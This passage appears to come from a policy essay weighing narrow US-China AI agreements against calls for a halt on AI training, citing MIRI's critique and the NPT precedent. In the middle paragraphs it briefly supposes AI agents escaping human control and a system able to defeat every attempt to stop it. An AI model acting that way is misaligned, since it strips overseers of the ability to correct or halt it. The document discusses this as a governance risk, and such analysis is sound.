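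The best reply accepts that both countries will continue to compete. A narrow agreement need not take away any AI capability, and an American lead does not protect Americans from an accident in their own laboratories or from a Chinese agent that no one in China controls. Longwalls acknowledges that AI systems are developing, loosely speaking, a mind of their own, and treats this as a reason to control the spread of the most advanced ones. The reply does not justify a cap on training, where Chinese cheating would be a much more serious danger.

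MIRI makes the opposite criticism, that narrow measures do too little. Scher and colleagues cite surveys and experts that put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that societies accept far less risk from nuclear power. An incident channel carries reports of accidents that have already begun, so it would be useless against a system that could defeat every attempt to stop it.

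If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, narrow measures are clearly insufficient. But they admit that the political will for a halt does not exist, and their own route to one begins with declarations, secure channels and notice of training runs. Refusing these steps would bring a halt closer only if governments were using them to avoid one. Their criticism applies most strongly to a narrow agreement with no plan for what comes next.

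Governments could partly address this by writing a trigger into the first agreement, such as a date or a test result that would oblige them to begin talks on limits. However, a duty to negotiate is much weaker than a duty to agree. The nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised in 1968 to negotiate an end to the arms race, but since February 2026 no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals.
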